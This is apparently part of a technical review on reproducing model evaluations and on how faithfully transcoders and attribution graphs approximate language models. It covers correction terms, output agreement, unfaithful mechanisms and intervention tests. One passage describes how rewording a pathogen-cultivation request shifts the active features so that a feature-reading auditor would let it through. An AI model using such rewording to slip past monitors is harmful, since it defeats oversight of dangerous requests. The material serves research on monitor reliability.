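An evaluator who runs a model on their own machines can make a result reproducible by recording enough detail. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the program and its version, the exact model file and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, the prompt template and any speed optimisations. Few researchers do so. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers had run language models themselves, and could confirm that 3,860 of them (43 per cent) came with code that specified its software environment.

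Repeating a run shows how much a score varies, but it doesn't reveal a consistent error. In Pape and colleagues' test, Ollama gave the same score of 61.87 per cent in all twelve runs, 16.6 points below the reference. Evaluators therefore need to compare different programs as well as repeat runs on one. Yuan and colleagues recommend drawing tokens at random over many runs and reporting the mean, the average length and error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. Finding rare behaviour also takes many runs. If a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of runs, an evaluator needs about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

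To check one particular run, such as an incident, an evaluator can feed the copy the recorded text and compare the probabilities at each token. The copy doesn't have to generate the same text by itself, so an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Gond and colleagues' checking step works in a similar way.

A safety result for a BF16 model may not hold for the 4-bit copy that users download. Kaya recommends comparing every compressed copy with its original on the same prompts, and including an 8-bit copy to show how many verdicts change when nothing important has changed. This requires access to both sets of weights. With a hosted model, the company can change the hardware, software or weights at any time, so Pape and colleagues advise evaluators to report the date and repeat important tests. They also ask providers to include an identifying code with each reply, and to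 change the code whenever the system changes.

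## How faithfully a readable model can stand in for a trained network

An exact copy of a language model gives the same outputs as the original, but it has the same billions of weights and is just as hard to understand. Researchers who want to know how a model reaches an answer therefore build approximate copies out of more readable parts. An approximate copy may give different answers from the original, or it may reach the same answers by a different method, as some of the networks built on the fly's wiring did. The second failure is harder to notice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

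Researchers usually replace the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that passes each token's list of numbers separately through two matrices. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network has more concepts to represent than neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. One active neuron therefore reveals little about what the model is computing.

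### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the kind that replaces a single layer's MLP as

TC(x) = W_dec φ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers as it enters the MLP, the two W are matrices, and the two b are lists of constants. The entries of φ's output are the features, which far outnumber the neurons. φ sets nearly all of them to zero. It may be ReLU, a version of ReLU that also sets positive values below a threshold to zero (JumpReLU), or a rule that keeps only the largest few values. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

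Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

loss = ‖TC(x) − MLP(x)‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards a short list of active features. A common penalty sums tanh(c × s) over the features, where s is the size of a feature's output and c is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, each strongly active feature adds about λ to the loss. Training therefore tends to keep a feature active only if it lowers the squared error by more than λ. A larger λ makes the copy easier to read but loses more of the MLP's computation.

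Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work at the AI company Anthropic and use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ lists the activations of the features in layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder matrix, the D are the decoder matrices, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. Several layers in a row often strengthen the same concept. Separate transcoders need a new feature for the concept in each of these layers, whereas a cross-layer transcoder may need only one.

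Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent.

### Circuit tracing and its correction terms

Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose most probable next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excludes both the easy tokens, on which the two models would nearly always agree, and the tokens the original got wrong, so the figure isn't an average over ordinary text. Part of the gap arises because errors build up across layers.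 The transcoder was trained on the original's activations, but in the replacement model later layers receive the outputs of earlier approximations, which were not in its training data.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate copy, the local replacement model:

1. They run the original on the prompt and save its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier one) and the factors it uses to rescale the activations.
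2. At every layer and token, they add a correction term to the transcoder's output, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's estimate.
3. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the saved values.

The resulting model gives exactly the same probabilities as the original on that prompt. Because attention and rescaling are held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the tokens, earlier features and correction terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as an attribution graph and remove the weak ones. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Together, these paths produced the answer 95.

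The correction terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that returned zero for every input would match just as well, with corrections equal to the whole MLP output. The match also holds only for the original prompt, because the corrections stay fixed when the input changes. Suppose an MLP doubles its input and the transcoder multiplies it by 1.6. For an input of 5, the MLP returns 10 and the transcoder returns 8, so the correction is 2. If an experimenter lowers the input to 3, the MLP returns 6, but the transcoder's 4.8 plus the old correction of 2 gives 6.8.

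Ameisen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by making the same change to the activations in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore most reliable over a few layers. The researchers also compared the influence that the graph assigns to one feature over another with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

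The size of the correction terms shows how much of a computation the transcoder has missed. In one example, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens through features, compared with 37 per cent when each layer had its own transcoder. In both cases the rest came from correction terms, which have no explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost everything active on the scrambled words was a correction term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

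*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over several steps. In the part of the network that handles text, features made up 84 per cent of the input to the features studied, but in the part that handles the image they made up only 46 per cent. Error terms, which included branches of the graph that were not followed, made up another 30 per cent in the image part.

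Fixing the attention patterns hides a different part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to the text following "(b)". It didn't show how the model had found the right option, because that step took place in the attention patterns.

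### How often the outputs match

Newer copies agree with their originals well over 50 per cent of the time, but the tests differ. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models store and retrieve facts about a user. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines what changed when developers turned a mathematics model into a reasoning model. The copy of the reasoning model keeps the earlier model's MLPs and adds small transcoders that imitate only the difference.

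| Source | Original model | Replaced parts | Tokens tested | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | All MLPs | Correct predictions made with under 80% confidence | 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion weights | All MLPs | One token in each of 150 prompts about memory | 98.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Changes to the MLPs since the earlier model | 5 million tokens written by the original | 86.4% to 90.8% |

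The 98.7 per cent agreement corresponds to 148 of the 150 prompts. The prompts ended partway through a fixed format, and in a third of them the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and keeping a fact. Agreement is easier in such cases than in free text. Mao and colleagues also do not make clear whether the copy included correction terms. If it did, agreement should have been perfect apart from rounding, and the test would provide little information about the transcoders.

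Even at 98.7 per cent, a copy soon produces different text. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that 100 tokens in a row all match is

0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

On average the first mismatch comes at about the 77th token, and the chance that 1,000 tokens all match is about two in a million. The estimate for 100 tokens is uncertain because 150 prompts are a small sample. A 95 per cent interval for the agreement runs from about 95.3 to 99.6 per cent, so the chance of matching 100 tokens could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about two-thirds.

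Errors probably aren't independent, since some texts are harder to predict than others. Suppose half the texts have 99.9 per cent agreement per token and the other half 97.5 per cent. The average is still 98.7 per cent, but the chance of matching 100 tokens is about 90 per cent for the easy texts and 8 per cent for the hard ones, or 49 per cent overall. Reruns of the original network can also diverge because of rounding, though in Gond and colleagues' test they typically diverged only after hundreds of tokens.

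A copy can write a different text from the original without writing a worse one. Hu and colleagues' best copy agreed with the original on 90.8 per cent of tokens, so it would match 100 tokens in a row only about once in 15,000 attempts. But the copies wrote coherent answers of thousands of tokens, about as long as the original's, and typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added. The strong error is therefore large and the weak error moderate. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to differences in training data, because MLPs that they retrained without any sparsity limit did only slightly better.

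Approximating a reasoning model by adding transcoders to an earlier model is easier than replacing whole MLPs. The earlier model alone chose the same token as the reasoning model 61 per cent of the time, and the added transcoders needed at most about 10 active features per layer for each token, compared with 20 to 200 in ordinary transcoders.

An accurate reconstruction of the activations doesn't guarantee an accurate output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a simpler alternative to transcoders. They kept only the most active MLP neurons for each token, set the others to zero, and multiplied the result by one trained matrix. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, this method reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its token probabilities were closer to the original model's. They found the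 same pattern in other models and concluded that some of what transcoders learn does not affect the model's behaviour.

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the extra matrix was trained directly to match the probabilities and transcoders usually are not. It still shows that reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well a copy will behave.

### Same outputs, different mechanisms

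*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a test on a network whose mechanism was known in advance, because the researchers had set its weights by hand. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and has to return 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. It does this in two steps:

- The first layer has four neurons. One computes max(0, a − b − 1), which is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1, and 0 otherwise. The others do the same for the other ways in which a pair can differ.
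- The second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with 0. The total is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But under enough pressure to use few features, it used none in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1 and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder had replaced the network's two-step calculation with a lookup table. Someone who relied on it would predict that cutting the connection between the layers does no harm, but the original network needs that connection to produce the answer.

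The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the Euclidean length of a single vector containing everything a feature writes, across all layers. If a feature writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers, that length is √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 9. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers therefore adds little to the penalty.

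Ameisen and colleagues consider shorter paths an advantage because they are easier to follow. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with their cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. They also acknowledge that shortening paths risks hiding steps. When a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer version didn't show.

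The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. When Gemma 2 2B continues a common software licence, the per-layer graph shows general features for lists of verbs working together with features specific to the licence, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling". It also shifted the prediction towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence, which the model could not have memorised. These results support the per-layer explanation, but only tentatively, because the true mechanism is unknown.

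A transcoder for a single layer can also learn a mechanism that the network does not use. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With random training data, the transcoder learned the same two features for each input. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the others 0. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this example and produced the whole answer, although the network processes the example like any other.

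The sparsity penalty again explains why, because the network's own method needs three active features for the repeated example, while a memorised answer needs only one. Memorising saves about 2λ each time the example appears, or 0.1λ per training example on average. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. Language models train on text that contains many repeated passages, so their transcoders could make the same mistake. But the models may have memorised those passages too, so a memorisation feature isn't necessarily wrong.

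### Matching derivatives

Comparing derivatives can reveal memorisation that comparing outputs does not. In the absolute-value network, a small change to the first input changes only the first output, but in a transcoder that has memorised the repeated example, it changes all three. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for every input and output. Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians of the network and the transcoder, which removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

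Olah doesn't claim that this solves the problem. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Real networks also spread each concept over several neurons that help represent other concepts, which adds small, irrelevant entries to the Jacobian. A good transcoder therefore shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this match in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. The similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. Olah's point about irrelevant entries may explain part of the low overall figure, but it doesn't easily explain why the features that differ from neurons contribute so little.

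When the same million-feature transcoder was trained twice from different random starting values, only about 22,000 features had a close counterpart in the other run. Nearly half of these shared features were copies of neurons, of which the layer has 20,480 if positive and negative activity count separately. A feature that depends on the random starting values is weak evidence about the original network.

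Transcoders find some concepts that single neurons miss. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the feature that best detected each phrase. The text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these concepts. Their tests used a separate transcoder for each layer and measured derivatives, not the effects of larger changes.

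### A formal critique and its assumptions

Ladner and Althoff argue that replacement networks are too fragile for safety work. In their example, the most active features for a request about cultivating a pathogen relate to pathogens, so an auditor who reads them would block the request. After a slight rewording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

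One study measured how many of a layer's 20 strongest features remained in the top 20 after a change of wording. Its headline figure, a 73 per cent drop in overlap after one word was replaced with a synonym, comes from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, a model from 2019. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output. The transcoders for four models did better: in the worst layer, about 13 to 16 of the 20 features remained in the top 20 after one synonym, and about 7 to 11 after a full rewording.

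The argument assumes that a faithful copy should show the same features for two sentences with the same meaning. But the original model, GPT-2, changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym, so some changes in the features may accurately reflect changes in the model's behaviour. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this.

A change of features may also be harmless if the new ones mean much the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, because the transcoder had learned many narrower ones. Showing that an interpretation has failed would require showing that the original network still represents the request as one about pathogens when the features no longer do.

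Ladner and Althoff also give a mathematical guarantee. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP on a set H of inputs if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

which means that no entry of the output is wrong by more than δ. This is a stated precision for one layer. Because it covers every point in a region, it can expose errors that a test on ordinary sentences would miss. In Olah's example, inputs close to the repeated one would reveal the memorised answer.

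The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of H. Ladner and Althoff include in H the activations produced by different wordings and all mixtures of them. A point halfway between two synonyms may correspond to no possible sentence, so the largest error may occur at an activation the model never produces. They also check each layer separately, using inputs from the original model, so a small δ in every layer doesn't limit the error of a full replacement model, in which each layer receives inputs that already contain errors. They propose linking the layers, but the region they could verify for one GPT-2 layer was about five times too small.

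Most of the detailed results concern GPT-2. A training method designed for verification reduced the bound δ for one of its sparse autoencoders by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive any change in the set. This may be because GPT-2's own activations change, so even a perfect copy would have to change with them.

### Testing an explanation on the original network

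Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, consider intervening on the original network a better test than comparing outputs. When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph included a feature for Texas. They suppressed this feature in the original model and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention would probably have failed if the graph had been wrong. The test isn't fully independent, however, because the features still come from the transcoder.

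Ameisen and colleagues' interventions are also less precise than their graphs. They usually changed several features at once, kept the attention patterns fixed and reported the layers where the change had the largest effect. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The interventions support the claim that Claude works out the last digit separately, but not every detail of the graph.

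Blind judging makes such tests more convincing. Mazur and colleagues ran the transcoder only for the MLP that contained the chosen feature and judged the final image, which depends on the whole generator. Suppressing the text features for a cat in the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of images, but suppressing them in the last two steps never removed it. In another test, they tried to correct the generator's tendency to make objects such as stop signs red when the prompt asked for another colour. Suppressing four features chosen with an attribution graph produced the right colour in 82.1 per cent of images. Suppressing features that were often active together, which researchers can find without a graph, produced it in 76.7 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, suppressing the features chosen with the graph destroyed the object less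 often, in 13.8 per cent of images compared with 21.7 per cent.

Hu and colleagues tested both the copy and the original. They traced the use of words such as "wait" to 2.4 per cent of the features. Removing these features from the copy more than halved the length of its answers without lowering accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing them in the original also shortened its answers, but accuracy fell slightly. The copy correctly predicted what the features do but slightly underestimated how much the original depends on them.

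### Which questions an approximate copy can answer

A readable copy is most useful for proposing a mechanism that researchers can then test in the original network. The copy's predictions are most reliable for effects only a few layers away, on inputs like its training data, where the correction terms are small.

A copy can also help locate a fault. Mao and colleagues' models could fail when extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it or using it in an answer. A diagnostic based on transcoder features identified the right stage for 76.2 per cent of failures, compared with 73.1 per cent for another language model that read records of what had happened. The gain is modest, and it requires only a consistent link between the features and the faults, not a complete account of the mechanism.

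A copy is much weaker evidence that something is absent from the network. A transcoder may have no feature for a dangerous concept, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features. In Claude, features for a familiar name suppress others that would lead it to say it can't answer. A graph of an invented answer would show the familiar-name features but not the suppressed ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

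The original network is nearly always better than a readable copy for measuring capabilities. A copy that recovers 50 to 90 per cent of the gains from reasoning training would make the model look less capable than it is. If the original does something dangerous on one prompt in 200, a copy that changes the answer on only 1.3 per cent of prompts could miss most of those cases or add more false cases than real ones.
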